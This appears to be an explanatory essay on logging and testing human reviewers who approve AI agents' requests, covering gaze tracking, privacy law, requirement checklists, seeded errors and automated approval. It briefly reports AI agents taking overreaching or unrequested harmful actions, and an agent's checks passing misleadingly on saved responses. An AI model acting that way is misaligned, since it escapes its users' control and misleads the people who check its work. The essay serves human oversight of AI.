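Meta has measured viewing time on a much larger scale. The company wanted to reduce the time that code changes spend waiting for reviewers, but worried that reviewers might respond by approving changes without reading them. As a safeguard, it also measured "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change, which should fall if rubber-stamping increases.

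Rigby, Rogers and colleagues used a measure of this kind, viewing time, in randomised experiments at Meta (*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, 2023). In one, they tested new software for suggesting reviewers on 82,000 code changes and found no significant change in viewing time (p = 0.58). In another, involving 12,500 code authors, they picked a named reviewer for changes that authors had sent only to a team. Time in review fell by 11.6%, but viewing time did not fall significantly.

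The first result supports the claim that reviewers probably did not start to rubber-stamp more than before. Rigby and colleagues read it more broadly, as an indication that reviewers were not rubber-stamping. Because it is an average, it also can't show who approved a particular bad change. Rigby and colleagues report that another tool, SmartBear's review software, has tracked viewing time since 2006 to pick out individual reviewers who looked too briefly for the size of the change. Judging whether viewing time separates good reviews from bad ones requires looking at the evidence on activity logs.

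### Following the eyes

None of these logs shows which part of the screen a person looked at, a limitation that Walkowski and colleagues acknowledge for their own viewer. A gaze record can narrow down where the person looked.

In *EYEMULATOR*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used eye-tracking recordings of 27 programmers, with gaze position estimated 120 times a second. They defined a fixation as a gaze that stayed in nearly the same place for at least 100 milliseconds, or about 12 estimates in a row. The original study had stored the on-screen position of every word and symbol of code, so they could match each fixation to the word or symbol whose box it fell in. About 3% of fixations matched nothing. This figure doesn't measure the error rate, because a fixation that landed in the wrong box would still have counted as a match.

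Laboratory eye trackers are impractical for most offices, so a webcam is the obvious substitute. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source research prototype that uses a webcam to track gaze inside a code editor. The user first looks at nine targets so the software can correct its gaze estimates for that person. The software uses five more targets to measure the remaining error, including vertical error relative to line height. It then smooths the estimates, waits for the gaze to settle, and records "line visits". Each record includes the line's text, the times, and the document version if available. Pauses and invalid readings interrupt a visit.

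Gaze logging takes the reviewer some effort because of the calibration. It is also unclear how well it works. Albarazi and colleagues give no accuracy figure and state that matching gaze to single lines during natural reading still needs evaluation. Their demonstration video uses the mouse pointer instead of gaze.

It will probably be difficult to tell from eye tracking which line a reviewer is reading. At 60 centimetres from the screen, an error of one degree moves the estimate by about a centimetre, and a line of code is typically about half a centimetre tall. Identifying the right line therefore requires an error below roughly a quarter of a degree. Good laboratory trackers are usually accurate to about half a degree, and webcams tend to be off by a few degrees. With a three-degree error, the estimate could be six lines out. A webcam might show that the shop's reviewer was looking at the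 filter rather than a panel on the far side of the screen, but it couldn't show which condition they were reading.

### Privacy and surveillance

Many careful people would dislike working under such a log, because detailed logs reveal a good deal that has nothing to do with their original purpose. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* draws on 112,396 logged events from 19 emergency doctors' shifts, about ten a minute. These events showed how long each doctor kept working on records after the shift ended, which was 1.3 hours at the median. The doctors might be glad to have that documented, or they might not want their employer to know.

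Employers also find new uses for data they already have. Meta used viewing time as a safeguard in experiments, but Rigby and colleagues also used it to predict who should review whose code, and it was the most important input to their model. That use is fairly benign, but with little more work employers could rank staff by seconds per approval. Such a ranking would be unfair to reviewers who printed the list of accounts or used a screen reader, because the log might show little viewing time for them.

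European law restricts this kind of monitoring but does not ban it. An interaction log tied to a named employee is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so the employer needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, and may not collect more data than that purpose requires or keep it longer than necessary. Consent is usually a weak basis, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Systematic monitoring of staff often also requires a written impact assessment. In Germany, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The United States has no general law of this kind, although some states, including New York, require employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring.

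*Agentic process evidence* notes that the EU AI Act does not specify a log for agent sessions, so an employer would have to defend the log's details on their own merits. The Act could also count against the log. Its high-risk uses include AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, and it already prohibits most use of AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data. Software that used gaze to judge whether a reviewer seemed bored would risk breaching that prohibition.

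It is unclear how privacy law classifies gaze data. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone, and a list of line numbers and durations probably doesn't qualify. But eye movements can hint at medical conditions, and the GDPR also gives health data special protection. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company to get written consent before it scans someone's face geometry, and it lets people sue for damages. A webcam gaze estimator has to locate the face and eyes. It is unclear whether that counts as such a scan, so a cautious employer would ask for consent first.

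### Limiting what the log exposes

One reply is to keep the record on the reviewer's machine. GAZEAIDE stores recordings locally by default, and its task recordings contain neither video nor a continuous stream of raw gaze estimates, though they may still contain sensitive code and conversations. Local storage also leaves the evidence with the person who has the most reason to delete it. The shop could have the software send a hash of the log to the server at approval, which would expose any later edit but wouldn't restore a deleted file.

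Aggregated data suits some readers of the log better than others. Meta's experiment software gives researchers averages and standard deviations for each group, and after 90 days it removes data that could identify users. The designer of the shop's approval screen needs only the share of reviewers who open the filter, not their names. Someone investigating the 312 refunds needs to know what one person did, which an average can't show. Averages also provide little privacy in a team of three.

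Hospitals offer a precedent for short retention. According to *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors*, the system overwrites the log of clinicians' interactions with one make of patient monitor after 90 days. Customers waiting for refunds would probably complain within that time. But an auditor who arrived a year later would find only the signature and the display record, with nothing about what the reviewer opened. A reasonable compromise is to delete the log by default, but preserve the relevant part as soon as somebody reports a problem.

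The strictest reply is to lock the log and open it only after an incident. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that retention and access follow the needs of each role. The shop could encrypt the log so that opening it requires two keys, one held by an investigator and one by a staff representative. It would need to define "incident" beforehand, or a manager could apply the term to any disagreement with an unpopular employee. It also couldn't promise staff that a court would never order it to hand over the log.

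The shop could reduce all of these problems by collecting less data. Five totals, one for each item on the list, would show that the reviewer never opened the sample of accounts, so the shop wouldn't need a webcam or a record of every mouse movement.

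## The case for recording questions, checks and changes

If the shop's reviewer had opened the sample of accounts, the viewing totals would be the same whether they searched it for unpaid refunds or only glanced down the rows. On the third view, the log should concentrate on what reviewers ask about the evidence, what they test, and what they refuse or change.

Asking a question, running a check or making a change takes more judgment than viewing does. A reviewer can leave a filter on screen for six seconds without thinking about it, but one who types "are any of these customers owed money?" must have thought of a way the deletion could go wrong. Recording the answer is useful too, because a reviewer who asked and got the number 312 can't later say that the refunds never came up.

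Anyone with access can also check this kind of record by rerunning the query on the stored list and seeing whether it returns 312, which they couldn't do with a colleague's glance at the filter. If the query proves useful, the shop can run it automatically before every deletion. Staff will probably mind this log less than one that tracks their eye movements and breaks, since it describes only work on the request.

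The log has to record the content of each check, because the entry "a query" could mean either a recount of the accounts or a search for refunds. Whether reviewers who run diagnostic checks catch more errors is a separate empirical question.

### What the entries would look like

Suppose a more careful reviewer had handled the deletion and found the mistake. The log could record this in several ways, and the simplest is a separate decision on each requirement that the deletion has to meet:

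```
requirement                  decision         evidence
no login for two years       satisfied        sample of 20 accounts
no refund pending            not satisfied    query 7
accounts can be restored     not checked      none
```

The last row is as useful as the others because it shows that nobody looked at the backup. A single approval or refusal would have left that out.

The reviewer can also give a reason that cites specific evidence, such as "Refused: 312 accounts on list 5e20 have refunds pending (query 7)". An investigator can then open that list and that query, which they couldn't do if the reason were only "looks risky".

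Query 7 is itself a stored test:

```
query 7:    count accounts on the list with a refund pending
run on:     list 5e20 (12,480 accounts)
expected:   0
result:     312
```

The log should record the query as well as the result, because a test can pass for the wrong reasons. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent's checks of a connection to an outside service all passed, but only because the software reused saved responses and never contacted the service. An entry reading "connection test: passed" would have been accurate but misleading. The log should also keep the agent's answers separate from query output. If the reviewer asks about refunds and the agent replies that there are none, the log should label this as the agent's statement.

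If the reviewer corrects the filter instead of refusing the request, the software can store both versions:

```
before:      last login before 2024-11-17
after:       last login before 2024-11-17, and no refund pending
accounts:    12,480 before, 12,168 after
edited by:   reviewer
```

The final line is there because reviewers often ask the agent to make the fix. If a reviewer did that and approved the new version without reading it, the before-and-after comparison would be the same as if they had rewritten the filter by hand.

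Finally, the software can ask for the reviewer's own judgment before it reveals the agent's. Nobody could judge 12,480 accounts one by one, but a reviewer could write down the rule they would use:

```
14:31:10   reviewer's rule   no login for two years, and no refund pending
14:33:02   agent's filter    no login for two years
14:33:02   difference        the agent has no refund condition
14:34:20   decision          refuse
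```

*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents such as grant proposals. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before the tool shows them the AI's. It then sets the two evaluations side by side, highlights the differences, and gives the AI's justification for each criterion with excerpts from the document. Reviewers can flag faulty reasoning and explain what is wrong with it, and the tool logs this feedback.

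The design is useful as evidence because the reviewer's first judgment exists whether or not they end up agreeing with the AI. It also takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues say that the excerpts let reviewers verify the AI's claims without redoing the whole evaluation, but by then the reviewers have already done their own. DOCUEVAL has been demonstrated only in a simulated review of one research paper, so it is unknown whether its reviewers catch more errors. If the AI leaves refunds out of its filter and the reviewer doesn't think of them either, the two filters will match even though both are wrong.

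### An experiment with court cases

The best example of requirement-level records comes from a study of default judgments, in which a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County gets up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

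They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had them review 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. For each case, students marked seven requirements as satisfied or not, such as whether the plaintiff had proved the date of the last payment. The study's website stored these decisions, the time spent on each requirement and the student's confidence from 0 to 100. Some students, chosen at random, also saw an AI assistant's recommendation for each requirement, with quotations from the case files. Worledge and colleagues treated the majority verdict of three trained annotators as the right answer.

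The comparison covers 204 case reviews from each group. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, at about 94%, and 12.8 seconds (25.9%) faster. Their confidence was 2.2 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The detailed record shows where the assistant helped. In 18 of the reviews, the plaintiff asked for more than its original complaint allowed. Students with the assistant caught 17 of these, and students without it caught 11. The assistant didn't improve results on the debtor's address, where students caught 12 of 19 defects with it and 13 without it. The website also kept each decision alongside the assistant's recommendation, so Worledge and colleagues could see that students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students got right.

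That last finding depended on having the right answers and a comparison group. In an ordinary office, a reviewer who entered "satisfied" beside an AI recommendation of "satisfied" could have traced the quotation to the case file or just copied the answer. DOCUEVAL avoids this ambiguity because the reviewer answers first, with no AI answer to copy.

The experiment also can't show that requirement-level decisions improve reviews, because both groups made them. Worledge and colleagues suspect that the checklist itself raised accuracy. Even without the assistant, students rejected 8 of the 11 cases with the most serious defects. The court had granted all 92 requests in one random sample, including six with such defects. But the students had more time than court staff, and they were inclined to reject, turning down 18% of the cases that had no serious defect.

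A real log should leave unfinished requirements blank. The website marked them all as satisfied when the ten minutes ran out. For the shop, that rule would record "no refund pending: satisfied" even if nobody had looked for refunds.

### Choices the agent made on its own

Reviewers can only question choices they know about, and an agent makes many without mentioning them. Sun and colleagues built an add-on for OpenAI's Codex that prompts the agent to review its own work after it reads a plan and before it finishes. The agent looks for important details the instructions left open, departures from the plan, and conclusions the evidence doesn't support. It records its findings, the evidence for them and what remains to be done, and asks the user any unresolved questions.

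Codex did five research tasks with and without the add-on. It disclosed the main problem in all five with the add-on and in none without it. One task was to choose the best setting for a classifier, and the plan did not specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of real cases that the classifier finds) mattered more. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 improved accuracy from 70% to 80% but cut recall from 100% to 33%. Without the add-on, Codex chose accuracy and didn't ask. With it, Codex asked and the user also chose accuracy, so only the second run has a record of a person making that choice.

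For the deletion, the add-on might have produced this:

```
left open:     instructions do not mention customers awaiting refunds
evidence:      filter 7be0 has no refund condition
asked:         "Should I keep accounts with refunds pending?"
answered by:   reviewer, "Yes, keep them"
```

The first two lines are about the agent. They become evidence about the reviewer only when the reviewer answers.

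Five tasks adapted from known failures, each run once under each condition, are thin evidence. A larger test suggests that the method would also raise many needless questions. Sun and colleagues gave AI monitors 50 histories of real coding sessions that contained a decision worth raising with the user, and 50 that did not. Using the same method of organising evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the histories with such a decision, but also 84% of those without one. GLM-5.3 raised false alarms on only 16%, but it caught just 54% of the decisions worth raising. Reviewers working with GPT-5.6 Luna would soon be answering its questions without thinking.

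### How accurate doctors' reasons are

Hospitals have tested written reasons on a very large scale. When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact badly with another, the software shows a warning. If the doctor overrides it instead of cancelling the prescription, many systems ask for a reason, usually from a menu. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, list several purposes for the question. The answer documents that the doctor knew of the risk, lets the pharmacist know this, and helps designers find useless warnings. Having to give it may also make the doctor reconsider.

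Doctors override most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) puts the average at 79.8%, and an earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), puts it at 90%. Many overrides are good decisions, because many warnings are irrelevant to the patient, but it is hard to say how many. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts, in which experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate.

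Two studies checked patients' charts to see whether the stated reasons were true. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often at a group of primary care practices in Boston. When a clinician had promised to monitor the patient, the researchers looked for an order for the relevant test within a set period, such as three weeks for a blood-clotting test. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined only the reason "Inaccurate warning", for three types of alert in intensive care.

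| Stated reason | What the charts had to show | Held up |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | An order for the test within the set period | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | The adjustment, or monitoring where the alert gave no dose | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Enough time for the newer drug to reach a steady level | 63 of 78 (81%) |
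| Inaccurate warning (allergy) | No real risk from the allergy | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Inaccurate warning (dose) | A dose that suited the patient | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Inaccurate warning (drug interaction) | No risk of harm from the interaction | 0 of 15 |

The figures from Slight and colleagues probably make doctors in general look worse than they are, since the sample came from the doctors who override most often, but the gap between the first and third rows is still large. "Has already tolerated" describes something in the past, while "will monitor" is a promise that a busy doctor can make sincerely and then forget.

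Promises such as "will monitor or take precautions" account for about 40% of the two million reasons that Wright and colleagues collected from ten American sites. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, 661 of the 742 overrides of a blood-pressure alert came with a promise, such as "will review chart". Wright and colleagues recommend letting doctors order the test from the warning itself, which only one of their ten sites had done, and only for a few interactions. Similarly, if a reviewer at the shop writes "will check refunds afterwards", the software could hold the deletion until someone runs the query.

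The zero in the last row is weaker evidence against the doctors than it looks. The researchers counted any interaction that could harm the patient as a real risk, however rare the harm, but the doctors may have meant that the interaction hardly mattered for a patient under constant observation. The menu had only six reasons, and a doctor who picked one couldn't add a comment.

Badly designed menus produce false records. At seven of the ten sites, doctors could answer a drug-interaction warning with reasons that belong to other kinds of alert, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", and Wright and colleagues counted 84,911 such answers. In two Saudi hospitals, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the most common reason was "physician approved override", which records the approval without explaining it. Free text isn't a safe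 alternative, since 68% of the 13,461 explanations doctors typed there were nonsense such as "CCCC". In *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that 20 prescribers gave more clinically appropriate reasons with a purpose-built menu than with a text box. A short menu written for the particular decision is probably best, though reviewers can still pick a stock answer from it or have an AI write one.

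All this counts heavily against recording reasons alone, but much less against recording checks. Slight and colleagues could tell which promises doctors had kept because the chart held the test orders, which are much like the shop's query 7. The reason recorded for an agent's request is about as useful as the evidence it points to.

### Careful reviews that find nothing

Suppose the agent's filter had been right, and a careful reviewer had spent twenty minutes on the request, found nothing wrong and approved it. The reviewer didn't refuse or edit anything, so a log that counted only challenges and changes would look the same for this review as for the nine-second approval.

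This would be the normal result of good reviewing, since most requests are harmless. Similarly, in the court experiment, only about 6% of the requirements that students judged had defects. A manager who judged reviewers' care by their refusals and edits would mostly be measuring how many bad requests each person happened to receive, and would give everyone a reason to make pointless edits.

The usual reply is that reviewers should record what they checked even when they agree with the agent. For tests this takes no effort, because the software can log a query whether it returns 0 or 312. "Refunds pending: expected 0, result 0" is good evidence that the reviewer considered refunds. A requirement marked "satisfied" with a link to that query is nearly as good. A judgment the reviewer entered before seeing the agent's filter is also still evidence when the two agree.

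Checks that reviewers make in their heads are harder to record. A reviewer who built the database may know that the shop settles all refunds within a month, so no account idle for two years could have one pending. They could say so in a sentence that a colleague could verify. Many won't, but a missing explanation doesn't show that the reviewer had no reason. Slight and colleagues found 80 overrides for which the doctor had chosen "other" without giving an explanation, and in 70 of them the patient's notes contained a possible reason.

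### The cost in time

Recording agreement takes much more time for a checklist than for a query. The research assistants who applied the full court guidelines for Worledge and colleagues averaged 14.1 minutes per case, about ten minutes more than court staff. At 30,000 requests a year, that would add roughly 5,000 hours. Most of the extra time presumably goes to checking rather than recording, but a court that demands an honest answer on every requirement has to allow time for both.

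The shop's position is worse if one employee handles 400 requests a day. Students without the assistant took about 49 seconds per requirement. At that speed, checking three requirements per request would take more than 16 hours a day, so the employee would have to tick boxes without checking. The shop could limit requirement-level decisions to deletions, payments and other actions that are hard to undo. If there were 20 of these a day, checking them would take about 50 minutes.

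An AI assistant might cut that by a quarter, as it did for the students. But the saving came from seeing the AI's answer and its quotations first, so an organization that wants its reviewers to judge independently would lose most of it.

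## The case for testing reviewers instead of recording them

Even if the shop spent those 50 minutes a day and kept every query, it still wouldn't know what share of bad deletions its reviewers catch. On the fourth view, that share is what matters. Customers waiting for refunds don't care whether somebody opened the filter. A reviewer who stops nine in ten bad requests and leaves no record protects them better than one who opens every panel, writes a careful note and stops one in ten.

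A seeded error is a known error that an organisation places among real items to see whether the reviewer catches it. Each seed is either caught or missed, so reviewers can't improve their score by keeping the material open for longer. The organisation can also use seeds to compare two approval screens, or a human reviewer with a program. Staff give up little privacy, since the organisation needs to store only one result per seed.

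### How seeding works

The errors have to resemble real ones. The shop could start with mistakes its agent has made or nearly made, such as a filter with a missing condition or a payment with an extra zero. The errors must also vary in difficulty, because one that everyone catches can't separate good reviewers from bad ones. US airport officials test screeners with fake weapons in X-ray images. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, officials may replace images that screeners nearly always catch and reassess those that screeners often miss, in case they are unrealistically hard.

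Approving a seed must not cause any damage. If the shop uses signed approvals, a reviewer who misses the seed produces a valid signature on a harmful deletion. The shop could mark the request's one-time number as already used before showing the request, so that the database service would reject the deletion.

Hospitals have a good model for the rest of the procedure. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They gave the cases fictitious names and matching records, and kept the results out of the official files. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, and none reported noticing one before then.

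The slow pace mattered because it kept cancer rare, raising the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. At that rate, the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The session differed in other ways too, since everyone knew it was a study, but many experiments have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. An annual exam full of bad requests would therefore probably make the shop's reviewers look better than they are.

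The software could give each agent request a 1 in 100 chance of being a seed, a request with a deliberately planted error. Reviewers can know that the organization plants errors without knowing when. If exactly one request in every hundred were a seed, reviewers could relax for the rest of that hundred once they had spotted it.

The detection rate is the number of seeds caught divided by the number shown. The shop should report it beside the share of harmless requests the reviewer refuses, because someone who refuses everything catches every seed. Evans and colleagues used 50 cancer-free mammograms to measure false alarms and found a rate of 20% in ordinary work.

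### How many seeds it takes

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a reviewer catches 15% of bad requests or 50%. It shows them *n* seeds and sets a pass mark. If each seed has the same chance *p* of being caught, and one result doesn't affect the next, the probability of catching exactly *k* is

```
P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)
```

Adding up these probabilities gives the chance of each kind of mistake:

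| Seeds | Pass mark | Chance that a 15% reviewer passes | Chance that a 50% reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 caught | 16.5% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 4 caught | 5.0% | 17.2% |
| 18 | 6 caught | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 30 | 10 caught | 1.0% | 2.1% |

Eighteen is the smallest number of seeds that keeps both risks below 5%. If 1% of requests are seeds, an employee who handles 400 requests a day will see 18 seeds in less than a week.

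Estimating the rate itself takes more data. A reviewer who catches 9 of 18 seeds has an estimated rate of 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 71%. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 50% of seeds from one who catches 40%, with the same 5% risks, would take roughly 265 seeds. The assumption that results are independent is also doubtful, since a reviewer who has just learned they missed a seed will probably read the next few requests more carefully.

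### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic used a seeded error to compare people with auto mode, the automated check it was about to make the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

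The testers caught the command 143 times (13.6%). The classifier behind auto mode, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked the command, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

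Using the testers alongside the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. This suggests that human reviewers may not catch much of what an automated check misses.

People also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the command's position.

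Because each person saw only one seed, the experiment also measures the group much better than it measures individuals. The group's 95% interval is about 11.6% to 15.8%. An individual result shows very little, since a tester who would catch half of all dangerous commands had an even chance of missing the only one they saw.

It is harder to know how far the 13.6% applies to developers at work. Testers had nothing of their own to lose, and they may not have known the project well enough to recognise a dangerous path. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones. Those participants had no software background, and the agent was doing everyday jobs such as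 booking travel. The catch rate clearly depends heavily on the task and the error.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the post announcing the new default. The post doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain the entire gap of 75 percentage points.

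### Fake threats in airport luggage

Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors by the psychologist Donald Broadbent. Its largest modern use is threat image projection, in which software adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When screeners see a threat, they press a button, and the software immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, they check the bag again without it. If they miss a projection, the software displays a message.

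At European airports, a screener whose detection rate falls below a minimum has to retrain, so the rate needs to be based on enough data. Hofer and Schwaninger studied 333 cabin bag screeners in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005) and found that even seven months of results were too unreliable to judge individuals. Most of the threats were too easy to detect, so nearly everyone scored highly. Screeners also raised false alarms at different rates, from 0% to 19% of the time when no threat was projected, so a high detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

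For *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed far more data, 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They found that about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, which took between 159 and 324 projections, depending on the half-year. The number is much higher than 18 because these screeners were mostly good and didn't differ much. It rose over time as average scores improved, and the scores may have improved because screeners got better or because they had learned to recognise the images.

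The scores predict how well screeners catch real items. Over the same four years, testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners, who caught 79% of them. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's projection score went with nearly 50% higher odds of catching an item. But screeners caught a larger share of the projections than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a 90% chance of finding a real weapon. Seeding therefore seems better at ranking reviewers than at measuring how often they catch real problems.

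One reason may be that the projected threats can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate 600 projections. Of these, 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene. For instance, a bomb might pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse. But the effect on scores was small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers estimated that removing badly aligned threats would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

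Tests are harder to keep secret when people carry them out. GAO reports that when a contractor repeated local officials' undercover tests at 40 US airports, screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. Officials suspected that screeners had been recognising the local testers. At the shop, reviewers could similarly come to recognise seeds written by a colleague they eat lunch with.

Airports also hope that projections make screeners better by making threats less rare and giving feedback. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested a similar idea with volunteers who searched images for simulated tumours. Adding fake cases raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, volunteers found more tumours but also raised more false alarms than under the standard method, in which two people read each image. They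 had apparently become more willing to report tumours but no better at recognising them. That could still suit the shop if wrongly refusing a deletion does much less harm than wrongly approving one. But a busy office could not tolerate a seeding rate anywhere near 44%.

Research on airport screeners offers some support for the decline that Anthropic saw in long sessions. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more projections after ten minutes. The first drop was only 2%, but the decline then accelerated. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time. The shop could copy that rule without recording what its reviewers read.

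### Letting software approve routine requests

If reviewers catch so little and get worse with every hour, the shop might do better to send them fewer requests. Software would approve the routine ones, and reviewers would concentrate on the rest.

Meta has done this with code changes on a very large scale. Over a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and the size of the changes that people submitted roughly doubled, mostly because of AI agents in the case of the first figure. Reviewers couldn't keep up. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the company's response, a system called RADAR. Most changes go through several checks, and a change that fails any of them goes to a person:

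1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting law, and automated tools with a poor record.
2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a serious failure. Depending on the source and the team, only the safest 5%, 20% or 50% of changes might qualify.
3. A language model reads the code. It must find only safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

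Changes from AI tools then wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them, before joining the codebase.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%.

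The safety figures are impressive but don't show that RADAR reviews better than people do. It picks the changes that look safest, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. A fairer test would randomly assign changes that qualify for RADAR to either RADAR or human reviewers.

Anthropic's data from real use have a similar weakness, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

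The argument also assumes that people judge better when they have less to judge, which the permission-policy study gives some reason to doubt. One group of participants decided on all 18 of an agent's actions. For another, software allowed eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten, seven of which were overreaching. A much larger share of the second group's requests were bad, yet it approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the first group. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the study can't show what would happen if someone's requests fell from 400 a day to 20. It does suggest that a shorter list won't help people who don't recognise a bad request.

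### What a detection rate leaves open

Seeding measures how often the shop's reviewers catch planted errors, but the 312 customers want to know about one approval. Suppose two reviewers each catch 40% of seeds. The first reads every request and notices 40% of the errors, while the second reads only half the requests and notices 80% of the errors in those. If the first reviewer approved the deletion, they had certainly read it, but if the second approved it, there is a five in six chance that they hadn't. An investigator would need a record of that review to tell the two cases apart, because the reviewers' detection rates are identical.

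The rate also applies only to errors like the seeded ones. A reviewer who is good at spotting payments with an extra zero might never think to check refunds.

Automation makes this harder because it leaves fewer requests to hide seeds among. If software approves 380 of the shop's 400 daily requests, the reviewer sees only 20, so a 1% seeding rate produces one seed a week, and 18 seeds take 90 working days. Raising the rate to 10% cuts that to nine days, but reviewers may then start to assume that any alarming request is a test. Pooling results across a team of ten is faster, but it measures only the team's overall performance.

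Keeping a detailed record, by contrast, becomes easier with only 20 requests a day. Those 20 would also be the requests that software couldn't safely approve, so they are the ones a customer or auditor is most likely to ask about later.

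## Does looking at the evidence show that it was understood?

With only 20 requests a day to review, the shop could record almost everything about each one, including the reviewer's eye movements. If the record for the deletion showed that the reviewer had looked straight at the filter, that would rule out the simplest explanation of the mistake, that nobody looked. But it wouldn't show that the reviewer understood the filter. Studies of radiologists, programmers and pilots suggest that people often look at a problem without noticing it.

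When people examine a screen, their eyes jump from place to place, and they take in detail during the pauses between jumps. These pauses, called fixations, typically last a quarter to a third of a second. Vision is sharp only close to the fixated point, so a person has to fixate on or very near a word to read it.

### Three ways to miss a nodule

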